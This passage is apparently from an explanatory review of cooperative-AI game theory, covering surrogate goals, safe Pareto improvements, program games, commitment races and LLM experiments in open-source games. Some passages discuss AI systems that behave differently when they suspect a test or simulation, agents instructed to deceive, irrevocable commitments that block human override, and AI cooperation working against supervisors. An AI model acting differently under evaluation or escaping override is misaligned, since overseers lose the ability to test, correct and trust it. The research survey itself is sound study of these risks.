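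Fine-tuning matched the responses most closely, the three-step method came a close second, and the simple prompt did much worse. But the three-step method had a smaller side effect than fine-tuning in 1,216 further scenarios where a model could prevent money from burning but nobody had made a threat. It changed the models' choices by roughly 1 to 5 percentage points, compared with a little over 5 for the prompt with step-by-step reasoning and about 9 for fine-tuning. The simple prompt made Claude 3 Opus much worse at standard capability tests, mostly because the model refused more often, while the three-step method had little or no such effect. However, GPT-3.5 often refused to rewrite threats, so its three-step results cover only 55 of the 101 scenarios.

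By default, some models in early trials never gave in to threats, while even strong models often gave in to pointless threats as readily as to real ones. The researchers had to write prompts that corrected both behaviors before they could test anything.

The results show that a model can play the target's part when its only options are to give in or refuse, but not that threateners would switch to threatening the surrogate goal. No threatener in the experiment had to decide whether the surrogate goal was genuine. A threatener who gets the same response either way also has no positive reason to switch. DiGiovanni proposes making the surrogate threat slightly more attractive. For example, Bob's agent could be as likely to give in when Alice threatens to burn $99 as when she threatens to spend $100 on advertisements.

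### Private information and harder bargaining

A one-dollar advantage is enough only if Bob knows Alice's costs. Baumann points out in *Challenges to implementing surrogate goals* that a threatener often has private information. For example, if Alice owns a newspaper, the advertisements might cost her only $60, so she would still threaten Bob's business. Bob could make his agent give in more readily to threats to burn money. More threateners would then switch, but Bob would lose more often. In *Surrogate goals and private information*, Baumann (2019) set out to model this problem quantitatively.

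Baumann also describes a tension between making a surrogate goal believable and keeping it harmless. People infer what an agent values from what it does, but Bob doesn't want his agent to spend money on a goal he doesn't share. Baumann answers that developers could build advanced AI systems whose goals others can inspect.

A more serious objection is that expecting an SPI may make people bargain harder. Suppose that without the new instructions, Aliceland would have appointed a cautious commission, which would have refrained while Bobbesia demanded, giving Aliceland 0 and Bobbesia 2. With the new instructions, a clash gives Aliceland 1 rather than −3, so its parliament has a reason to appoint a more aggressive commission. If both commissions then demand, each country gets 1, and Bobbesia is worse off than without the agreement. The two assumptions don't rule this out, because they concern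 how given commissions play, not which commissions the parliaments choose. An aggressive commission is also dangerous when it meets a country that has made no such agreement.

Paying the commissions according to the second table gives them a reason to avoid a clash, but the parliaments still decide whom to appoint. Oesterheld accepts that this is a problem. In a remark that DiGiovanni quotes, he describes someone who will hand their resources to an AI system in 20 years and makes many decisions differently until then, knowing that the system will have a surrogate goal. The problem is smaller if the agent adopts the surrogate goal first and then makes all the bargaining decisions itself, since it would dislike the surrogate threat as much as the real one.

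DiGiovanni distinguishes two conditions that could reassure the other party. Under participation independence, a party demands the same whether or not the other party takes part in the SPI. Under foreknowledge independence, it demands what it would have demanded had it known in advance that the other party wouldn't take part. A party that demands 60% either way, but would have demanded 50% had it known that the other party wouldn't take part, meets only the first condition. It is an open question whether the second is necessary. The Aliceland example suggests that the first is not enough, because the parliament could appoint its aggressive commission before it knew whether Bobbesia would sign.

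Oesterheld also identifies what he calls a gap in the justification for SPIs. An SPI is better than the default instructions, but that doesn't show that players should choose it over their other options. For example, Aliceland could publicly order its commission to demand with an army whatever happens. If Bobbesia's commission then backed down, Aliceland would get 2, more than the 1 it expects from the SPI when each side demands a quarter of the time.

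One solution Oesterheld proposes is to split the decision in two. A player first adopts the surrogate goal and only then considers other commitments. It can still make the same aggressive commitments, but their consequences are less harmful. Another solution is to find a change that improves on whatever the players would otherwise have done, including any commitments.

### Programs that renegotiate

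DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé (2025), in *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games*, take the second route. Each player chooses any default program and places it inside a renegotiation program, which works as follows:

1. If the other program doesn't renegotiate, run the default program.
2. If it does, work out what the two default programs would do against each other.
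3. If both renegotiation programs propose the same Pareto improvement on that outcome, carry it out. Otherwise, play the default outcome.

In their example, two AI assistants must agree on one of three meeting times. The first gives their principals payoffs of 3 and 1, the second 1 and 3, and the third 1 each. If the assistants don't agree, both principals get 0. Suppose each default program always proposes its own principal's favourite time. Renegotiation programs that replace any disagreement with the third time then raise both payoffs from 0 to 1. Each principal can still get 3 if the other side's default program accepts that principal's favourite time.

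If the two programs don't agree on an improvement, the result is the same as before, and if they do, both players do at least as well. A player therefore seems to lose nothing by renegotiating, but this requires each player to be certain that the other won't punish renegotiation, that is, treat a renegotiation program worse than the default program inside it. DiGiovanni and colleagues find such punishment implausible, because a renegotiation program acts just like its default program toward a player who refuses to renegotiate. But the 2026 agenda concedes that other parties might rely on cruder information, such as whether a program renegotiates at all, and bargain harder against every program that does. The robustness of the result depends largely on whether they would bargain this way.

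The players also have to propose the same improvement. If one wants disagreements to lead to the first meeting time and the other wants the second, they still have not resolved their disagreement. Oesterheld and Conitzer call this the SPI selection problem.

DiGiovanni and colleagues solve part of it by letting each program name a set of acceptable outcomes, which can depend on the other program's set. They find each player's lowest payoff across all Pareto-efficient outcomes, meaning those that nobody can improve on without hurting someone else. This is roughly what the player would get by giving in completely. A player can safely offer a fallback that gives the other player no more than the other's lowest efficient payoff, because the offer doesn't reward hard bargaining. If both players make such offers, each gets at least their lowest efficient payoff, which is 1 in the meeting example.

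Macé, DiGiovanni and Clifton, in *Individually incentivized safe Pareto improvements in open-source bargaining*, apply this to mutually assured destruction. If both sides would rather yield to any demand than face annihilation, the programs avoid annihilation. The result assumes that the players commit independently, that every commitment is perfectly credible, and that nobody expects the others to bargain harder in response to the offers.

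The guarantee can also be weak. In the Demand Game, an outcome in which an armed country invades an unarmed one is Pareto-efficient, because the invader gets 5 and can only get that much if its neighbour gets −5. Each country's lowest efficient payoff is therefore −5, and a guarantee of −5 doesn't rule out a war in which each side gets −3. The 2026 agenda adds that the published algorithm for these sets needs revision, because it offers the fallback unconditionally, which gives the other side a reason to bargain harder.

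### Token games

Renegotiation programs and surrogate goals both require players to see how the other side makes decisions. In *Promises Made, Promises Kept*, Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2025) look for SPIs that need only commitments others can check afterward from the players' actions. Courts or a concern for reputation could then enforce those commitments.

In their example, two countries dispute a newly navigable sea passage. Each can claim the disputed part by announcement or with its navy. Each could also claim the whole passage, including the other's waters, but these actions are strictly dominated.

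Before they act, the countries agree to play a token game. Each secretly writes "announcement" or "navy" on a piece of paper, and they reveal the papers at the same time. The words have no effect by themselves, but the countries have committed to particular real actions for each combination of words.

| | Both announce | One sends its navy, the other announces | Both send navies |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
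| Default game | 2, 2 | 5, 0 | −10, −10 |
| Token game | 3.2, 3.2 | 5, 2 | −4, −4 |

Each payoff in the token game is 0.6 times the default payoff plus 2. The two games are therefore isomorphic, and the countries should play them alike, but no outcome of the token game is worse for either country. (Sauerberg and Oesterheld print −5.5 for the last pair, but their formula gives −4, which a coin toss between 2 and −10 achieves.)

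The improvement comes from the dominated actions, in which a country claims the whole passage. If both countries do this, one with its navy and the other by announcement, they get 8 and −1. A public random draw that gives one country the 8 two-thirds of the time yields average payoffs of 5 and 2. Neither country would choose these actions without an agreement, but an agreement can use them to reach the larger total.

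In *Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements* (November 2026), Sauerberg and Oesterheld measured how often SPIs exist. They generated 50,000 random two-player games of each size from three to nine actions per player, drawing every payoff uniformly between 0 and 1.

| What the players can commit to | Games with an SPI |
| --- | --- |
| New payoffs for representatives, as in the Demand Game | 6.4% |
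| A single agreed outcome | 7.5% |
| A token game | 9.0% |
| A token game, with destruction of some of their own payoff | 10.6% |
| A token game, with payments to each other | 46.3% |

Payments make the largest difference, but 71% of the games in the last row have SPIs that benefit only one player. Payments also give the players more to disagree about. When both players could gain, they preferred different SPIs in about 63% of games with token games and payments, but in only about 3% with new payoffs for representatives. Random payoffs are a rough guide to real disputes, so the comparison between methods is more informative than the percentages.

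The game of Chicken shows how the need to keep a game isomorphic can rule out an SPI. Two drivers head toward each other, and each can dare or swerve. They get 3 each if both swerve and −9 each if both dare. If only one dares, that driver gets 5 and the other gets 1. To keep the game isomorphic, an SPI must multiply all of a driver's payoffs by the same number and then add the same constant to each. The outcomes that give 5 and 1 can't improve for one driver without hurting the other, so those payoffs have to stay the same. The only way to keep both 5 and 1 the same is to leave every payoff unchanged, including the −9 for a crash.

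The same reasoning prevents a plain token game from improving the Demand Game, whose payoffs of 2 and 0 must stay fixed. Oesterheld and Conitzer's instructions avoid this obstacle by having the commissions treat an outcome worth 1 as if it were worth −3. Checking that the commissions do this requires the transparency that token games were meant to avoid.

Payments don't help in plain Chicken, because every outcome except the crash already has the highest possible total, 6. They help if the first driver gets 6 instead of 5 for daring alone. Only that outcome then has the highest total, and payments can raise the first driver's crash payoff from −9 to −6 while the second driver's payoffs stay the same.

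For plain Chicken, Sauerberg and Oesterheld bring in an outside bettor. The drivers play a token game and promise never to crash in reality. If both choose "dare" in the token game, they pay the bettor 24 in total, which leaves each with −9, the same as in a crash. They sell the right to this payment in advance and split the price. If each dares with probability 1/6, as in the game's mixed equilibrium, that right is worth 24/36, or 2/3, and each driver gains 1/3 if the bettor pays full price. Only the bettor needs to estimate how likely both drivers are to dare. The bettor must also be unable to influence how they play, and the drivers mustn't learn the price until they have played, since a high price would suggest that the bettor expects both to dare.

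## Can real AI systems show their code and bind themselves?

Most of these schemes need code that the other side can read and rely on. Conitzer and Oesterheld (2023), in *Foundations of Cooperative AI*, argue that such code could become common as people hand more decisions to AI. The Cooperative AI Foundation gave their lab, Carnegie Mellon University's Foundations of Cooperative AI Lab (FOCAL), $500,000 to develop decision and game theory that would help advanced AI agents cooperate.

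Their example is two charitable funds, each with its last $10,000 to give away. Both value work on global warming at 2 units per dollar. Each values cleaning its own town's streets at 3 units per dollar and gets nothing from clean streets in the other town. If both give to global warming, each fund gets 40,000 units, and if both clean streets, each gets 30,000. A fund that cleans its own streets while the other gives to global warming gets 50,000 and leaves the other with 20,000. Subtracting 10,000 from every figure gives the Prisoner's Dilemma table, in units of 10,000. If AI systems manage the funds, the funds might publish the systems' code because donors ask for it or so that outsiders can find bugs.

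Oesterheld told Filan that program games are "quite a literal direct model" of such cases. He also sees a partial precedent in governments. Their laws and constitutions let outsiders predict some of their choices, and a rule such as never negotiating with terrorists works rather like a line of source code.

The model assumes that the parties want to show their code, that the code they show is the code that runs, that the other side can understand it, and that it stays in force.

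### Why a party might hide its code

Trading firms already have programs trade against one another for large sums, but they keep those programs secret. Oesterheld argues that this is because trading is usually close to a zero-sum game, in which one side's gain is the other's loss, so a firm that reveals its strategy only helps its competitors. Auctioneers do publish their rules, but this makes only one side of the auction transparent.

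A party may also want to cooperate but keep some information private. *Commitment Games with Conditional Information Disclosure* (DiGiovanni and Clifton, 2023) gives the example of two countries close to war over a territory. Country 1 proposes a split but doesn't know whether Country 2's army is weak or strong.

Suppose a strong Country 2 would win a war 60% of the time and a weak one 20%. The whole territory is worth 1, and each side loses 0.1 by fighting. A strong Country 2 then expects 0.5 from war and a weak one 0.1. If Country 1 thinks Country 2 has only a 25% chance of being strong, it does best to offer 10% of the territory. A weak Country 2 accepts and a strong one fights. Country 1 expects only 0.3 from war with a strong Country 2, so both would have preferred a split that gave Country 1 40% of the territory and Country 2 60%.

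Country 2 could prove its strength by admitting inspectors, but the inspectors would also discover a weak point that Country 1 could attack. If Country 2 would lose more from such an attack than it would gain from the better split, it keeps the inspectors out and the war goes ahead.

DiGiovanni and Clifton propose making disclosure conditional. Country 2's program reveals its secrets only if Country 1's program commits to the agreed split and to leaving the weak point alone. If Country 1 submits any other program, it learns nothing and faces punishment. They prove a folk theorem showing that such programs can sustain in equilibrium every efficient outcome that gives each party at least what it could secure against opponents who punish it while keeping their secrets. Secrecy matters because a punishment may not work against a party that knows the punisher's weak point.

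This is a good answer when the secret is a fact that the program holds. It helps a trading firm less, because the firm's secret is the program itself, and in a zero-sum game the firm has nothing to gain from an agreement. The theorem also assumes that a party can refuse to disclose but can't forge what it discloses. DiGiovanni and Clifton describe these abilities as "inaccessible to current systems" and offer the result as an upper limit on what transparency could achieve.

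### Is the code shown the code that runs?

The simplest safeguard is a host that both sides trust. Each party submits its program, and the host runs both and carries out the results. This suits a short program that makes a single decision. It is less attractive for a large AI model, because the developer would have to hand over the model's weights, the learned numbers that determine its behaviour, which are very expensive to produce.

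Hardware attestation lets the developer keep the model on its own machines. A secure processor computes a fingerprint of the software it has loaded and signs it with a key built into the chip. The other party checks that the fingerprint matches the code it inspected. This adds fairly little overhead to running a model, but the other party has to trust the chip. Researchers with physical access to the machines have extracted signing keys from several commercial designs, and anyone who has such a key can sign a false fingerprint. This weakness matters here because the developer has both physical access to the machines and a reason to cheat.

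Cryptographic proofs of inference can show which model produced an output without relying on trusted chips. The developer publishes a fingerprint of the weights and attaches to each output a proof that those weights produced it from a given input. Producing the proof takes far more computation than running the model, so the method is hard to use for a large model that makes many decisions. The proof can keep the weights secret, but then the other party can't learn from them what the model will do. At best, the other party could test the model beforehand and then demand proof that the same model made the real decision.

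Both methods show only which model produced an output. The owner might still ignore the output, or run a second system that undoes the first one's commitments. This is much harder when the program directly controls a payment than when it produces a statement of how a company will behave.

### Understanding a neural network

In *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving*, Lin, Zhu and colleagues (2025) explain why one network can make little use of another's weights, even if it gets the true ones. The weights are a very long list of numbers with no labelled part that decides whether to cooperate, and quite different lists can produce the same behaviour. Even for ordinary code, Rice's theorem rules out any general procedure that decides how every program will behave.

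People can still prove things about particular programs, especially ones written to make proofs easy. For neural networks, verification software can prove narrow facts, for example that no slight change to a certain image changes the label a network gives it. The claim "This system cooperates with every system that cooperates with it" is far broader. Oesterheld raised this doubt with Filan, who replied that the proof-based work is probably best read as a model of agents with good beliefs about each other, which may fall short of proofs. It is unclear whether anything like Löb's theorem holds for such beliefs, and without it the argument that two FairBots cooperate fails.

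The other party can run the network without understanding it, but as with Alice's sandbox test of Bobble's system, this works only if the system can't tell the test from the real interaction. Conitzer and Oesterheld describe how a selfish system that can't tell might reason. If it is in a simulation, cooperating will persuade the other party to trust it in the real game, so it may cooperate even though it would rather cheat in the real game.

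Conitzer and Oesterheld suggest that a regulator could use the same uncertainty against a harmful trading strategy that is hard to detect on a real exchange. The regulator would run copies of trading agents on a simulated exchange and charge their owners real fines. They compare this with the Volkswagen emissions scandal, in which the cars' software recognised the official test and cut pollution only during it. The regulator's scheme could fail in the same way if trading agents recognised the simulation.

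Philosophers also disagree about how an agent should reason when it can't tell whether it is in a simulation. Suppose there is a 50% chance that the other party simulates the agent once before the real game. When the agent finds itself about to act, some philosophers would put the chance that no simulation takes place at 1/2. Others would say 1/3, because an agent that is simulated faces the choice twice. Two systems with identical goals could therefore act differently in the same test.

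### Updates and human override

A program in a program game has to stay fixed only from the moment the other side reads it until the program acts. For a single payment, this might take seconds. But developers often replace their models within months, so a promise to share profits for ten years, or to retaliate against a later breach, has to survive many updates.

Human override is harder to reconcile with commitment. If Row's developer can edit the program after Column's program has read it, Column has to trust the developer, not just the program. But if nobody can edit it, nobody can correct a mistake. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan et al., 2025) calls commitment "dual-use" for this kind of reason. An AI system that can commit to erasing private information is easier to trust with it, but the same ability could stop people from intervening when the stakes are high and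 could make extortion more effective. It would be sensible to make only narrow, short-lived commitments irrevocable, though such commitments don't cover many of the conflicts researchers most want to prevent.

### Commitment races

An agent that can bind itself may also have a reason to do so before anyone else. *The Commitment Races problem* (Kokotajlo, 2019) considers agents that choose actions only by their expected consequences, regardless of how the situation came about. Such an agent makes a threat whenever it expects the victim to give in, and gives in to a credible threat whenever it expects resisting to be worse. In the game of Chicken, the first driver to throw out the steering wheel wins, because swerving is then the other driver's best option.

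DiGiovanni describes two AIs competing for a resource. Each can lock a successor into demanding 60% of it. If only one does so, the other may do best to accept 40%, so each has an incentive to commit first. But verification takes time, and both may lock in the demand before either learns what the other has done. The demands would then add up to 120%, and neither successor could back down.

Kokotajlo points out that an agent loses the race to commit first if it learns of the other's commitment before making its own, whichever came earlier in clock time. Knowing more about the other side can therefore be a disadvantage. Both agents would do better if they learned more before committing, yet each gains by committing early. Kokotajlo uses this to answer the objection that a clever AI would see the disaster coming, since the race pushes the AI to commit before it has thought the matter through.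 Another objection is that ruinous threats are fairly rare among people. Kokotajlo answers that an AI, unlike a person, can bind itself by altering its code, and that reputation may restrain a powerful AI less. These arguments are reasons to take the problem seriously but don't show that it will happen, and Kokotajlo is "not certain that this is a big problem".

The AIs could try to escape this race with conditional commitments, each demanding 60% unless it verifies that the other has made an incompatible commitment. DiGiovanni explains why this may not end the race. If Row's AI is known to back down, Column's AI can commit unconditionally to demanding 60%, leaving Row with 40%. Each AI therefore has a reason to keep its own commitment unconditional.

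An AI could also commit to resisting anyone who demands more than a fair share. This works if both sides mean the same thing by "fair". Kokotajlo imagines two AIs that use different standard formulas for dividing gains. One uses the Nash bargaining solution, which maximizes the product of the two sides' gains. The other uses the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution, which gives each side the same fraction of the most it could gain. When they meet years later, each regards the other as a bully, and their commitments lock them into war.

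A trusted host that accepts both programs at the same time would remove the delay, but both programs could still demand 60%. The remaining approach is a safe Pareto improvement, such as the one DiGiovanni calls simulated conflict. The two AIs agree that if bargaining fails, they will honor the outcome of a simulated war instead of fighting a real one. This seems the most promising of these proposals, but the AIs would have to consider it before they start locking in demands.

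### Language models that write programs

Language models can read and write code, so researchers can now test program games with something closer to real AI agents. In *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025) began by testing whether models understand strategic code. They took 239 programs for the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma from a public library and asked models whether each would cooperate in all ten rounds against an opponent that always cooperates. The best model, OpenAI's o4-mini, was right 88% of the time when the researchers removed comments and replaced the programs' class names, and 84% of the time when they replaced every name in the code with a meaningless string.

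Current models would probably do better. The test was fairly easy, though, because it involved only one very simple opponent and nothing in the library was written to fool a reader. Oesterheld recalled an early program tournament in which many entries searched the opponent's code for particular words. The winner, as he remembered it, contained those words and defected anyway.

Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner then had copies of one model, Kimi K2, write programs to play against each other. Each match had ten stages. At each stage, both agents saw the opponent's previous program and wrote a new one in Python. The two new programs played ten rounds, each with access to the other's code. The researchers told some agents to maximize their payoff, some to do so without deception or exploitation, and some to deceive when it helped.

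The deceptive agents gained little from it. They and the plain payoff maximizers exploited the cooperative agents, but only moderately, and agents of every type generally did best when paired with a cooperative one. The researchers also calculated what would happen if the more successful types became more common. In the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, a population could settle on either the cooperative type or the deceptive type, depending on its initial mix of types. In a second game, where players move around a grid and can take each other's coins, plain payoff maximizers took over completely.

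Both games lasted several rounds, so ordinary reciprocity could also have sustained cooperation, which makes it hard to tell how much came from reading code. The programs read their opponents' code most at the first stage and much less afterward, and in the Prisoner's Dilemma they became simpler and closer to tit for tat. A one-shot game would be a better test.

These experiments make a model's scripts transparent, but not the model itself. The experimenters run each script exactly as written, so the opponent can rely on it for one stage. The model can then replace it, and the old script doesn't reveal what the new one will do. Lin and colleagues also have language models write and interpret readable programs, because networks can't usefully read each other's weights. This approach could work for decisions people are willing to leave to a short program, such as how two funds split a donation,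 but it gives no assurance about anything else the model does.

### Mediators and contracts

Models may not need to read code if someone else can enforce an agreement. *CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang et al., 2026) compares several such arrangements across six models and four games like the Prisoner's Dilemma. The closest to a program game is mediation, in which players may delegate their move to a third party whose plan is public. For example, the mediator might cooperate for both players if both delegate, and defect for a player who delegates alone. With the payoffs in the Prisoner's Dilemma table, both players get 3 if they both delegate, and a player who stays out while the other delegates gets at most 2. This creates the same incentives as CliqueBot, but the players only have to trust the mediator.

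In the table below, a score of 0 equals the result when everyone defects, and a score of 1 equals the result when everyone cooperates. The last column shows the scores after a simulation in which more successful models became more common.

| Arrangement | Average score | After selection |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 0.07 | 0.02 |
| Repeated play with the same partner | 0.59 | 0.99 |
| Mediation | 0.70 | 1.00 |
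| Contracts with payments between players | 0.80 | 1.00 |

Showing players their partners' past behaviour worked less well, with two versions scoring 0.32 and 0.23. In theory all of these arrangements can sustain cooperation, so the differences come from how well models use them. Tewolde suggests in *A Science of Cooperation Infrastructure* that contracts and mediators make the changed incentives easy to see, but warns that other versions of each arrangement might rank differently. At least for simple games, a trusted third party seems a more practical route to cooperation than mutual transparency. However, cooperation between AI systems can also work against the people who supervise them.

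### Learning to respond to each other's parameters

A theoretical result comes closer to the case where the networks themselves are transparent. *Parametric Open Source Games* (Todorov, ten Napel and Müller, 2026) replaces each program with a numerical parameter. Row's probability of cooperating rises with the sum of Row's parameter and γ times Column's, and the same rule applies to Column. The coupling γ measures how strongly each player responds to the other's parameter, with no response at γ = 0.

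Each player repeatedly adjusts its own parameter in whichever direction raises its own payoff. Suppose Row raises its parameter slightly from the point where both players cooperate half the time. Row's own probability of cooperating rises by some small amount x, and Column's rises by γx. In the Prisoner's Dilemma table, cooperating costs a player 1 and the other's cooperation is worth 2, so Row gains 2γx − x. This is positive when γ is above 0.5. For a general symmetric game with two actions, the threshold is

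γ* = (T + P − R − S) / (R + T − P − S),

where R is the payoff for mutual cooperation, P for mutual defection, T for defecting against a cooperator and S for cooperating against a defector. The table's payoffs give (4 + 2 − 3 − 1) / (3 + 4 − 2 − 1) = 0.5.

The threshold shows only which way learning moves from near that starting point. Todorov and colleagues use a separate test to check whether the cooperative endpoint is an equilibrium. They also assume that each player has full access to the other's parameters, and in the basic model the coupling is part of the rules, so a player can't choose to ignore the other. The model therefore assumes the transparency and some of the commitment that real systems would have to establish.

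In a further experiment, a small neural network turned the parameters into actions, and the strength of the coupling was also learned. Players that started with a coupling of 1.5 reached high payoffs, but those that started with none did not reliably learn to cooperate. This fits earlier experiments that Conitzer and Oesterheld cite, in which standard learning algorithms settled on mutual defection in program games even though cooperation was also an equilibrium.
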